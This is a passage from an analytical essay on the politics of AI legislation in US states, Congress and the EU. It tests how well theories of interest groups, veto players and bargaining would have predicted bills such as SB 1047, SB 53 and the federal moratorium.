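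Most of these laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, to respond when someone mentions suicide, and to protect minors. A forecaster using Jacobson and colleagues' account would have expected broad support for such laws, because the problem was new, disclosure is a mild remedy, and neither party had an established position on AI companions. A forecaster could also have made the same prediction just from knowing that politicians of both parties favor protecting children.

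The parties do disagree about the details. Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight. Republicans often want the stricter rule on these provisions, so a model that equates conservatism with opposition to regulation would get the parties' positions backwards.

Democratic states have since gone further. In September 2026 California required chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and undergo independent audits. In October New York banned a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18 (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). If the earlier agreement was a pseudo-consensus, Republican legislators should be less willing to copy these laws than they were to copy the first ones.

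### Why sponsors, votes and laws give different answers

Party leaders influence which bills reach a final vote, so those votes can misrepresent how often AI bills split the parties. Suppose legislators introduce 20 AI bills, ten of which would split the parties. Leaders who want to avoid a fight bring eight of the easy bills and two of the divisive ones to the floor. A study of only those votes would find that a fifth of AI bills split the parties, when the true share is half. Votes can also overstate division, because leaders sometimes bring up a divisive bill to make the other party vote against something popular.

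This matters for the 99.8% and 84% figures because at most 32 of the 181 bills in Parinandi and colleagues' list could have supplied those votes. A Republican committee chair who dislikes a consumer-protection bill can refuse to hold a hearing, and that opposition will never appear in a roll call. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their study, which includes only bills that became law.

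Lopsided votes are also common on other subjects. Even in the polarized US Senate of 2021–22, 27% of roll calls were strongly bipartisan votes in favor, according to *Collective contributions to polarized voting* (2025). A near-unanimous vote on AI is therefore weak evidence that AI is unusually bipartisan. Some votes also cover more than AI. Nebraska's legislature passed its chatbot rules 49–0 after attaching them to a bill on farmers' data, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

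Sponsorship is also hard to interpret, because introducing a bill takes little effort and some sponsors want attention more than a law. Sometimes the record shows no party because the bill has no individual sponsor. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 chatbot laws. Democrats were the lead sponsors of eight and Republicans of four, while the other four came from committees or a state budget. Two of these last four are from Iowa and Idaho, both Republican states, so a count of individual sponsors would understate Republican involvement.

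Whether a bill becomes law depends heavily on who controls the state. In Oklahoma, where Republicans control both chambers, a Republican chatbot bill and a Democratic one each passed at least one chamber in 2026, but neither became law. In Arizona, the Democratic governor vetoed a Republican's chatbot bill. A count of enacted laws would show no action in either state, although many legislators in both voted to regulate chatbots.

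### Which AI bills divide the parties?

| Kind of bill | Do the parties divide? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in jobs, loans or insurance | Usually | Colorado's party-line vote in 2021; mostly Democratic votes in Virginia in 2025 |
| Frontier models | Sometimes | Only Democratic-controlled states have enacted broad safety rules, but some Republicans sponsor or support them |
| Companion chatbots | Rarely, except over age checks and parental oversight | Laws in states under either party's control |
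| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Rarely | Laws in most states |
| Government's own use of AI | Rarely, unless it involves policing | Idaho's unanimous vote; high passage rate for governance bills |
| Economic development | No clear pattern | State votes from 2019 to 2022 |

Bills on frontier models are the hardest to classify. The laws in California, New York and Illinois make the issue look partisan, but the RAISE Act passed New York's Senate with 58 votes when the chamber had only 41 Democrats, so at least 17 Republicans must have voted for it. Republicans in other states have proposed related bills. One in Ohio would license independent organizations to verify that companies have reduced the risks of AI, according to *States continue to focus on AI early in 2026* (Joseph, 2026).

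Those Republicans may be exceptions, or they may show that the party has not decided on a position. Roll calls can't yet settle the question because few Republican-controlled chambers have held a final vote on a frontier bill. Opposition from the Trump White House also makes such bills riskier for Republicans to support than their content alone would. A forecast based on these years that Republican states won't regulate frontier models might therefore not hold under a different president.

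## Would theories of interest groups have predicted the sides?

Economists and political scientists had theories about who fights over regulation long before anyone wrote an AI bill. Four of the best known make different claims: that groups act when each member has enough at stake, that companies benefit from moral campaigns, that shared beliefs hold allies together, and that whoever defends current policy usually wins. A forecaster could have applied each theory on the day a legislator introduced a bill. Anyone who applies them now already knows what happened, and most are loose enough to be made to fit it. When a theory seems to fail and its defenders explain why, it matters whether they could have given that explanation beforehand.

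### Who has enough at stake to organize?

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it, contrary to the common assumption. In a large group, members enjoy the results of a successful campaign whether or not they helped, and one person's help hardly affects the outcome, so a self-interested member does nothing. Small groups do better because each member has more at stake.

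Suppose a bill would cost five AI developers $20 million each and prevent $200 million of expected harm to California's 39 million residents. The benefits are twice the costs, but the average resident gains about $5, which is not worth an afternoon of calling legislators. A developer will pay for lobbying if

$$\Delta p \times v > c$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much the lobbying lowers the bill's chance of becoming law, $v$ is what the developer would lose, and $c$ is the price of the lobbying. With $20 million at stake, a $500,000 campaign pays off if it lowers that chance by more than 2.5 percentage points. The other four developers benefit without paying. Olson therefore expected even small groups to lobby less than would be best for them, with the biggest members paying more than their share.

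Large groups can still organize if members get something that outsiders don't. Olson thought that most large lobbies were by-products of organizations that people had joined for other reasons. Y Combinator fits this well. Founders join it for money and training, so it already had a list of people to ask for signatures against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz had more at stake in the bill than any single start-up did because it owned shares in a great many of them. A forecaster could have known in February 2024 why founders join Y Combinator and how widely Andreessen Horowitz invests, but she would also have had to guess that investors would fear a bill that didn't apply to their companies.

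The political scientist James Q. Wilson developed a grid that sorts policies by who gains and who loses. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains that the grid classifies changes in policy, so a forecaster has to ask who would gain or lose compared with the present.

| | Concentrated costs | Dispersed costs |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated benefits | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight | Client politics: the winners lobby and the losers barely notice |
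| Dispersed benefits | Entrepreneurial politics: the losers resist, and the bill needs a champion who can rouse the public | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organize |

SB 1047 is a case of entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers would have paid for a benefit spread over everyone. The theory predicts that those developers would oppose the bill and that it would need an energetic champion. OpenAI, Google and Meta did oppose it, and Scott Wiener championed it.

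How far the bill got is harder to explain. Olson thought that a single industry usually gets its way on questions that mainly concern that industry, such as a tariff or a tax loophole. A bill about a handful of rich companies seems to be such a question, so the companies should have been able to stop it in committee, but both houses passed it by wide margins. Melnick discusses the same implication for environmental policy, where Olson's logic suggests that the interest in clean air will always lose to the companies that pollute. But Congress passed a strict Clean Air Act in 1970, so there was evidence against this part of the theory long before AI legislation.

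Olson's best defense is that he limited his theory in the original book. He wrote that business as a whole is not especially powerful on broad national questions, because it then has the usual problems of a large group and faces unions and other organized opponents. SB 1047 did eventually involve unions, Hollywood actors and members of Congress. But a forecaster in February 2024 would have had to decide whether the bill was a narrow question or a broad one, and it looked narrow.

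The theory is worst at explaining the bill's supporters. If people won't campaign for clean air, they should be even less willing to campaign against a catastrophe that may never happen. Olson conceded that his theory was not very useful for charities and causes. He saw that treating donations as purchases of a feeling of moral worth would make the theory impossible to refute. He also suggested in a footnote that people who expect a practically infinite benefit, such as a utopia, might rationally contribute even in a large group, because even a tiny share would be worth the effort. Preventing human extinction is arguably a benefit of that size. This argument explains why the Center for AI Safety exists, but it does not help predict whether the actors' union will also support the bill.

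The grid's most natural prediction about the moratorium was wrong. The moratorium looked like client politics, because AI companies would have gained a great deal and the cost would have been spread over everyone state laws protect. The House vote fitted this, since Marjorie Taylor Greene said she hadn't known the provision was in the bill. But governors, attorneys general and more than 140 civil-society groups then organized against it. A defender of the grid can reply that some of the costs were concentrated, because state officials would have lost power and musicians legal protection. A careful forecaster could have seen this in May 2025 by reading the state laws at risk. That would have moved the moratorium into the box for interest-group politics, where the grid predicts a fight but not who joins each side.

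SB 53 shows a different weakness in the grid. It falls in the same box as SB 1047, since a few developers pay and everyone benefits, so the grid predicts the same sides. But the number of registered opponents fell from well over 100 to nine. The formula does better here because SB 53 cost developers much less, and a smaller $v$ justifies less lobbying.

The EU AI Act doesn't fit in a single category. Its high-risk rules affect employers and banks across the economy, while its rules for general-purpose models affect a few developers. Sabatier (1991), in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, recommends classifying the parts of a law separately, and cites a study that found different politics around different parts of the 1972 Federal Water Pollution Control Act. This is sensible advice, but a forecaster couldn't have applied it to the chapter on general-purpose models in April 2021,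 because the Commission's proposal didn't have one.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and regulatory capture

Companies sometimes like expensive regulations. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle described learning this in the 1970s at a federal council that reviewed proposed rules. He had expected industry to welcome his help in removing costly rules, but some industry representatives feared he would succeed.

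Yandle explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because they stop legal sellers from competing. The two groups don't need to cooperate or even like each other. Yandle thought such efforts succeed most often when the public is worried about a problem and the solution also moves money from one group to another.

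A related idea is regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971. He argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Wilson thought such theories were misguided and sent students to study federal agencies to test them, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. The resulting book covers nine regulatory programs. Wilson acknowledged that he had no particular system for choosing them, according to DeLong's review, *Models of Regulation*. The book can therefore show that capture isn't universal, but not how common it is.

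Many critics of AI safety bills have made this kind of argument. They say large developers should welcome strict rules because they can afford lawyers, tests and auditors, while their smaller rivals can't. In this account, researchers who sincerely fear a catastrophe are the Baptists. In New York, for example, the American Innovators Network claimed that the RAISE Act would hand the market to the biggest companies.

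The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory holds that some companies support regulation because they profit from it. A forecaster who believed this in February 2024 would have expected OpenAI, Google and Meta to support SB 1047, but all three opposed it. Among the large developers, Elon Musk's xAI came closest to fitting the theory, since a late entrant might gain from rules that slowed its rivals, but Musk had supported regulation before he founded the company.

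One defense of Yandle is that his critics applied his idea carelessly. A rule raises a rival's costs only if the rival has to obey it. SB 1047 applied only to the largest models, so most small companies were exempt, and the large ones stood to pay without gaining much protection from them. Anyone could have seen this in the bill's text on the first day. But the bill was also harder on developers of open-weight models than on developers of closed ones. OpenAI and Google mainly sold access to closed models and competed with Meta's free ones, so on this reasoning they had a motive to support the bill. Yandle's theory therefore predicts that OpenAI and Google would oppose the bill if their important rivals were start-ups and support it if their important rival was Meta.

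Another defense is that the large companies did want regulation, but at the federal level. A weak federal law could protect them from fifty state legislatures. OpenAI made that case against SB 1047, and several companies asked for preemption in 2025. A forecaster could have predicted in February 2024 that large developers would oppose strict state bills and ask for a federal law instead, and the prediction would have been a good one.

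The prediction was right, but it doesn't support Yandle's bootlegger theory, in which a company wants a rule because it hurts competitors. The framework that OpenAI requested was "purely voluntary", so it would have hurt nobody, and the moratorium that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft later lobbied for contained no federal safety rules. The simpler explanation is that these companies wanted less regulation. If a theory counts both support for a bill and opposition to it as evidence of the same hidden motive, it can't help anyone predict which will happen.

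Companies do seem to have influenced the content of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Wiener negotiated with TechNet and dropped the audits, and Governor Kathy Hochul replaced most of New York's bill with California's text. This is capture in the everyday sense that the regulated industry helped write its own rules. But those changes made the laws cheaper to obey, whereas a company hoping to use them against poorer rivals would want compliance to be expensive.

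The theory gives no clear prediction for the moratorium. A large company can cope with fifty different state laws more easily than a start-up can, so it might have preferred to keep them. But the strictest state bills applied only to large companies.

Yandle's idea works better for some less famous bills. Amazon and Microsoft, which would have got Nvidia's chips sooner under the GAIN AI Act, supported it alongside groups that campaigned for it on grounds of safety or patriotism. In Idaho, the bail industry helped a bill on software that advises judges whom to release. In Europe, an association of small technology firms wanted the makers of large models to share its members' duties. In each case a forecaster could identify a particular provision and who would profit from it. SB 1047 had no provision like this for OpenAI or Google.

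Unions can be bootleggers too. Yandle wrote that industry and labor both want protection from technological change, and his claim fits SAG-AFTRA's campaign for laws on digital replicas quite well. The union wanted to protect its members' work, and the public was worried about deepfakes.

Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. A more recent working paper, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), describes the phenomenon as universal but finds that which moral arguments succeed depends heavily on the administration in office. That finding fits how advocates promoted chip controls to Republicans as an "America First" policy.

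### Coalitions of belief

Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework starts from what people think is true and right. It treats everyone who works on a policy area for years, including officials, lobbyists, researchers and specialist reporters, as one community. Members who share beliefs form coalitions and coordinate what they do.

Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe three levels of belief. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust markets or governments, and people almost never change them. Policy core beliefs concern one field. In AI, they would include whether frontier models are dangerous enough to need binding rules, and whether states should write them. Secondary beliefs are about details, such as whether a company should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days, and are the easiest to change. Members of opposing coalitions also tend to overestimate each other's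 power and malice, which is known in the framework as the "devil shift".

It follows that coalitions should last a decade or more, because the beliefs that hold them together hardly change, and that amendments should win over only opponents who objected to details.

For individuals, beliefs predict sides better than financial interests do. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had warned publicly about AI before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and they supported it, as did Musk. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also backed the bill, although many of them presumably had a financial stake in their employers' success. According to an abstract by David Blair, published by IPPA, an association of policy scholars, the framework's central assumption is that shared beliefs, more than overlapping interests, bring coalitions together. The employees' support for the bill is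 evidence for that assumption, and about as direct a test of it as AI politics has produced.

The advocacy coalition framework works badly for companies. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A forecaster who treated the statement as the companies' policy core belief would have expected all three to support a state bill sponsored by the center's political arm. OpenAI and Google opposed it. Perhaps the executives believed the statement but thought a state law was the wrong response, or perhaps the companies' lobbyists had more say than the executives did. The framework doesn't specify whose beliefs count when a company's chief executive, lobbyists and engineers disagree.

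The August 2024 amendments satisfied Anthropic, which had objected to details, but not the California Chamber of Commerce, which had rejected the whole bill. This seemed to fit the second prediction. But within a year the Chamber was asking only for amendments to SB 53, another state law on frontier models. Either its core belief had changed remarkably fast, or its opposition had never rested on a core belief. The second is more likely, since lobbyists have good reason to present a complaint about costs as a matter of principle. This makes the framework difficult to use in practice, because the evidence for a group's beliefs is mostly what the group says.

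The framework does better in Europe. In the Commission's 2020 consultation, businesses wanted weaker requirements than NGOs did, and the two were still on opposite sides when the EU debated delaying the Act in 2026. Digital-rights groups also kept almost the same goals throughout. The membership of the two sides did change, though, as Mistral did not exist when the Commission proposed the Act. Markard (2015) similarly found that coalitions in Swiss energy policy stayed largely stable after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, although new technology had changed both the issue and the set of people involved.

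The moratorium looks like a clear failure for Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, since Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both opposed it but share few deep beliefs. A defender could say that the two were never one coalition in Sabatier's sense. Garic (2025) explains in *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems* that members of an advocacy coalition have to share beliefs and coordinate to a meaningful degree. Some of the moratorium's opponents only wanted the same vote. This defense is reasonable and follows from the original definition, but it means the framework can't predict who will be on the same side of a bill.

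It could have predicted in July 2025 that the moratorium's opponents would later split, because people who agree only on rejecting something should split once they have to decide what to support. The opponents did split in June 2026, over the draft federal law that combined safety rules with a freeze on state regulation. A forecaster would not have needed to know anything about the draft to make this prediction.

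Scholars who use the framework also warn that it explains little about new issues. Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) write that it is largely unclear how people organize in a young policy field, probably because their beliefs about it are not yet settled. Beliefs about AI were surely unsettled in 2024. Sabatier recommended studying a policy for at least a decade, and less than three years have passed since Wiener introduced SB 1047, so a full test of the framework on AI safety won't be possible until the 2030s.

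Sabatier also wrote in his article that people mostly use research to support positions they already hold, and that a single study rarely changes a major decision unless it is excellent work from a source everyone respects. This held up well. Both sides quoted the expert report on SB 53 selectively, but Wiener also strengthened the bill in response to it.

### Betting on the status quo

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) followed the same 98 Washington issues as Hojnacki and colleagues for four years. They chose the issues by asking lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, which brought in obscure disputes as well as famous ones. Policy had not changed on 68 of the issues after two years, and on 58 after four. When it did change, the change was more often large than small.

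Money made little difference. The richer side got what it wanted on between 45% and 56% of issues, depending on how Baumgartner and colleagues measured resources. This is partly because when one powerful group gets involved, its rivals do too, and partly because most sides include both rich and poor groups. In a failed campaign to repeal a 3% tax on telephone calls, for example, the phone companies supplied the money and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to show how the tax affected ordinary people.

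The book's theory would have predicted mixed sides on AI bills. Hollywood actors gave SB 1047 publicity that computer scientists could not, and Fei-Fei Li gave its opponents an academic reputation that investors lacked. But the theory does not predict who will be on each side. The book covers outcomes in much more depth.

The book's simplest lesson is to predict that current policy will survive. That was right for SB 1047, which would have created a law on frontier models when California had none. It was also right for the moratorium, when states were free to regulate AI and the companies wanted to change that. Much of the industry won the first fight and lost the second. The book's rule covers both outcomes without any assumption about how powerful the industry was, while Olson's theory would require a different explanation for each.

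The same prediction was wrong for the AI Act and SB 53. The best defense of the book on the AI Act is that it covers Washington, whereas most European Commission proposals eventually become law, as anyone could have pointed out in 2021.

One could defend the book on SB 53 by pointing out that it gives a lot of weight to the executive branch. By its estimate, defenders of current policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. If Newsom's decision to commission the expert report counts as pushing for change, then a law was the likely outcome by the book's estimate. But the moratorium was part of President Trump's own main bill, so by the same reasoning it should probably have passed. A forecaster would have got one of the two wrong either way, SB 53 by assuming that current policy would survive or the moratorium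 by going by the executive's position.

A forecaster could also take a probability from the book, since policy changed on 30 of its 98 issues within two years, or about 31%. Giving each of the four AI measures a 31% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.10 on each of the two that failed and 0.48 on each of the two that became law. The average is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. This is weak evidence against the book, because people remember these four measures partly for how far they got, while the 98 issues included many that nobody remembers.

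Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) disputes that money matters so little. It argues that the total resources on each side may cancel out while a small top tier of established groups still gets its way. The book offers some support for a weaker claim, since on seven issues the defenders of current policy had far more resources than the challengers, and they won six. AI bills may be similar, because few campaigns can match the combined budgets of Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. But those three supported the moratorium, or policies close to it, and lost.

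### Right, wrong or no clear prediction

The table below marks each theory on its most natural reading, using facts that were public when legislators introduced the measure. For SB 53, it uses the July 2025 version because the original bill contained almost nothing. The first three theories are marked on how well they predicted who took which side, and *Lobbying and Policy Change* on how well it predicted whether current policy would survive. The words in parentheses show how much judgment each mark required.

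| Theory | SB 1047 | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson, with Wilson's grid | Right (little) | No clear prediction (much) | Wrong (some) | Wrong (some) |
| Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists | Wrong (some) | No clear prediction (much) | Wrong (some) | No clear prediction (much) |
| Sabatier's advocacy coalitions | No clear prediction (much) | Right (some) | Wrong (much) | Wrong (some) |
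| Baumgartner and colleagues | Right (little) | Wrong (little) | Wrong (some) | Right (some) |

The theories made 12 clear predictions, and only four are marked right. Marking Olson's prediction for SB 1047 took little judgment because the bill obviously put its costs on a few companies. Marking Sabatier's for SB 53 took a lot, since one can argue that the coalitions were stable and Wiener just wrote a bill that fewer people minded. Marking Yandle's for SB 53 depends on how much weight to give Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, against the large developers that stayed publicly silent while their trade association opposed it.

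A more generous marker would accept any defense that someone could have stated beforehand. Yandle would be right about SB 1047, because the bill exempted most of the rivals it was supposed to hurt. Olson would be right about SB 53, because it cost companies less, and about the moratorium, because governors had power to lose. Counting the executive's position would make Baumgartner and colleagues right about SB 53 but wrong about the moratorium. The total would rise from four to seven out of 12. But someone could also have stated defenses that point the other way, such as the one about OpenAI's rivalry with Meta, and a forecaster would have had to choose among them all without knowing the result.

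For companies alone, it is much simpler, and at least as accurate, to assume that they oppose rules that would bind them and support measures that would remove such rules. This assumption correctly predicts the positions of OpenAI, Google and Meta on SB 1047, most European businesses on the AI Act, and the largest technology companies on the moratorium. It also matches what many of them asked for in private on SB 53. Its main failure is Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 and opposed the moratorium. It doesn't cover unions, governors, churches or child-safety groups, whose positions were the hardest to guess.

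## Would models of bargaining and veto power have predicted the outcomes?

Theories of interest groups try to predict who takes which side. Models of bargaining and veto power take the sides as given. They predict whether a bill will pass and what it will contain, based on what each legislator or government wants and the rules for passing a law. Their predictions are more precise, so it is easier to tell when they are wrong.

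### The median legislator

Most of these models represent every possible policy as a point on a line. For frontier AI regulation, 0 could mean no rules and 100 the strictest rules anyone has proposed. Each legislator has a favorite point on the line and votes for whichever option is closer to it.

Suppose five legislators have favorite points of 10, 30, 60, 70 and 90 on a policy scale. The legislator at 60 is the median, and no other proposal can beat 60 in a majority vote. Anything lower loses the votes of the legislators at 60, 70 and 90, and anything higher loses those at 10, 30 and 60. The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948. If it held everywhere, a forecaster would only need to know what the median member wanted.

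SB 1047 shows why that isn't enough. The median member of each house voted for it, and it still did not become law.

### Krehbiel's pivots and SB 1047

Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) added the procedures of the US Congress to the line. As MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides present the game, the median legislator first proposes a bill or accepts current law. The senator whose vote would complete the three-fifths majority needed to end debate then lets the bill proceed or blocks it. Finally, the president signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds majority. Krehbiel uses the term "pivots" for the people who could change the result at these stages by switching sides. He argues that the decisive vote is usually the one needed to defeat a filibuster or a veto, not the one that completes a simple majority. Gridlock is therefore normal even when one party controls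 both chambers and the presidency.

California has no filibuster, which leaves the governor and the legislators who could override him. The California Constitution's *Article IV* requires two-thirds of the membership of each house for an override, so being absent or not voting has the same effect as a no vote. An override takes 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members.

| House | Needed to pass | Final vote for SB 1047 | Needed to override |
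|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 21 | 30 | 27 |
| Assembly | 41 | 48 | 54 |

The Senate had three more votes than needed, while the Assembly had six too few. In theory, supporters might have found those six among the nine Assembly Democrats who had not voted.

Six more votes probably would have changed nothing, because the legislature has not tried to override a governor since 1979. CalMatters found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both houses by more than two-thirds. In 2021, all but 10 of the 66 bills he vetoed had passed by that margin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The governor's all-powerful veto* (2021). The day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed another of Scott Wiener's bills, on the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers. It had passed the Assembly 70–0 and the Senate 38–2. Wiener called that veto "deeply bad" but did not ask his colleagues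 to override it.

Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, told CalMatters that legislators are loyal to their party and fear for their own bills, because an angry governor vetoes more of them. Thad Kousser of the University of California, San Diego, suggested that some legislators are glad to let the governor kill a bill so they don't have to vote against it. If he is right, some of the 48 Assembly members who voted for SB 1047 did not particularly want it to become law and might also have refused to override the veto.

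A forecaster should therefore model the governor's veto as final. Newsom would then sign any bill that he preferred to current law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that current law in 2024 is at 0, SB 1047 at 60, SB 53 at 30 and Newsom's favorite point at 25. He vetoes SB 1047 because it is 35 points from his favorite point, while current law is only 25 points away. He signs SB 53 because it is only 5 points away. He would make the same two decisions with any favorite point between 15 and 30. Newsom could therefore have made both decisions without changing his mind, but nobody could have measured his favorite point in 2024.

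The model also wrongly implies that California would have had a law in 2024, a year before it did. A governor at 25 would sign any bill below 50, so legislators who knew his position would have sent him one at 49. In Krehbiel's game everyone knows what everyone else wants, so legislators never pass a bill that will be vetoed. But Newsom vetoed 931 of the 6,641 bills he received between 2019 and 2025, or 14% (Micheli 2025, *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?*). Either legislators often misjudge him or they have other reasons to pass bills they expect him to veto, such as pleasing the groups that asked for them. In 2026 they sent him new versions of proposals he had already vetoed, including one on data centers (La 2026, *Newsom shot down these proposals. They're back on his desk*).

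The theory would still have helped a forecaster in August 2024 focus on Newsom rather than the vote count, but she could not have used it to predict his decision. Most bills that reached him became law, so the base rate favored a signature, and the best evidence against one was his warning about overregulation that May.

In Washington, the filibuster pivot explains why Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill. With 55 senators in 2027, Democrats would need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on a federal AI law. They would also need either President Trump's signature or the votes of about a dozen Republican senators and 34 House Republicans to override his veto.

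### Counting veto players

Three years before Krehbiel's book, Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, proposed a theory of vetoes that applies to any country. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before current policy can change. It can be an institution, such as a president or a chamber, or a party in a governing coalition. Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their preferences are further apart, and when the members within each one are more alike. Internal agreement makes change harder because a divided chamber has several possible majorities, and rewording a bill may win one of them over, while a chamber whose members all want the same thing offers fewer such openings.

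Counting veto players can't explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed, because California's veto players were the Senate, the Assembly and the governor in both years. Tsebelis designed the theory to compare political systems, and it does better at that. California, New York and Illinois, the states with broad laws on frontier models, each had one party in control of both chambers and the governorship. Congress, where most bills need votes from both parties, has passed no such law. A forecaster could have used the theory in early 2024 to predict that some states would act before Congress did, but many people expected that without using the theory.

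None of the European Union's 27 governments has a veto over a law like the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy needed a fourth government to block it in the Council, so the pivot in December 2023 was whichever other government was closest to joining them. The Council was divided, and Parliament got its binding rules for general-purpose models. This fits Tsebelis's claim about divided bodies, but it is only one case.

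### Riker and the vote of 99 to 1

William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) is about how many people join the winning side. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* quotes his rule that people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". If 51 senators share a $102 million prize, each gets $2 million, but if 99 share it, each gets about $1 million. The first 51 therefore have good reason to keep the others out.

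Riker's rule did not apply to the Senate vote to remove the moratorium, in which 99 senators voted for removal when 51 would have been enough. He derived the rule for situations in which one side's gain is the other's loss, members can pay each other to join, and everyone is rational and fully informed. Removing the moratorium gave the winners nothing to divide, so they lost nothing when more senators joined them. A forecaster could have seen before the vote that it didn't meet the rule's conditions.

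The model fits the bargaining before the vote much better than the vote itself. The 47 Democrats and the three Republicans who already opposed the moratorium made 50, one short of a majority. Marsha Blackburn would have been the 51st, and she was the senator Ted Cruz offered concessions to. If every other Republican had stayed loyal, her vote would have decided whether the moratorium survived. Other Republicans may have privately been ready to vote against it, in which case she mattered less than she seemed to.

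Once Blackburn had abandoned the deal, no other senator's vote could change the result. But governors and child-safety groups would still see how each senator voted, so Cruz and others who had wanted the moratorium had little reason to vote for it. The final margin mostly shows how senators thought it wise to vote once the outcome was settled. It is a poor guide to their opinions of the moratorium, since Cruz voted against his own proposal and Republican leaders tried to revive preemption that autumn.

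The House had passed the same bill by one vote, which is almost exactly what Riker's theory predicts. But its members were voting mainly on taxes and spending, not on the moratorium.

### Two ways to predict a compromise in Brussels

For an EU law, the useful forecast is what the law will contain. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita built a model for this kind of problem. It uses three numbers for each participant: their position on the issue, how much influence they could use, and how much they care about the issue, which researchers call salience.

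Arregui Moreno (2006), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Mechanisms in the EU Decision Making Process*, explains the steps. Each participant considers challenging each of the others to adopt its position. For participant A, the value of challenging B is

$$s\,[\,p\,g-(1-p)\,l\,]+(1-s)\,g$$

Here $s$ is how much B cares, on a scale from 0 to 1, which the model treats as the chance that B resists. If B resists, A wins with probability $p$. A gains $g$ if B adopts its position and loses $l$ if it has to adopt B's. Suppose $g$ and $l$ are both 10 and $p$ is 0.6. Challenging B is worth 6 to A if B cares moderately ($s=0.5$), but only 2.8 if B cares a lot ($s=0.9$). A challenges B if this value is higher than what it expects from leaving B alone.

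A participant that receives several challenges responds to the one that demands the smallest move. The participants then repeat the process from their new positions until they stop moving, usually after about three rounds. The forecast is the weighted median of the final positions, the point with half of the total influence and salience on either side.

The compromise model leaves out the rounds of bargaining. It takes the average of the starting positions, giving more weight to participants that are powerful or care more. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, writes it as

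$$O=\frac{\sum_i x_i\,p_i\,s_i}{\sum_i p_i\,s_i}$$

where $x_i$ is a participant's position, $p_i$ its power and $s_i$ its salience. There is also an exchange model, in which two participants trade, each giving way on the issue it cares about less.

Robert Thomson and colleagues tested such models in *The European Union Decides* (2006), using 162 disputed issues from 66 Commission proposals. They asked people close to the negotiations to place each government, the Commission, Parliament and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. Arregui Moreno analyzed up to 154 of these issues and found the following average errors, in points:

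| Issues | Compromise model | Exchange model | Bueno de Mesquita's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.5 | 25.2 | 28.8 |
| Same procedure as the AI Act | 27.3 | 26.1 | 29.8 |
| EU internal market | 31.3 | 27.8 | 33.8 |
| Only two possible outcomes | 38.1 | 28.9 | 39.6 |

These errors are large, and Golub notes that a plain average of everyone's positions, ignoring power and salience, did just as well as the compromise model. The true errors may be larger still, because some interviews took place after the decision, and people who know how a negotiation ended may remember the starting positions differently. Thomson, for example, discussed a directive on chocolate with one informant a month after its adoption.

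A dispute over fishing subsidies shows how extra steps can make a forecast worse. Governments were deciding how much of its old fleet an owner had to scrap to get money for new boats. Most wanted to keep the existing rule, which was 0 on the scale, and they did keep it. The weighted median of their starting positions was also 0, a perfect forecast. But in Bueno de Mesquita's model, the four participants who wanted a stricter rule moved the others toward their position over several rounds, and the forecast rose to 64. The compromise model forecast 36.

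Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, defends the older model by citing evaluations in which it was right in about 90% of more than 1,700 cases. A critic pointed out that in one of these evaluations, by the CIA, the analysts who supplied the inputs had also been right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that the model got the exact outcome twice as often as the analysts did, but concedes that most of the evaluations don't explain how they measured accuracy. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita’s Group Decision Model*, tried to rebuild the model from his publications and reported significant errors and obscurities in them.

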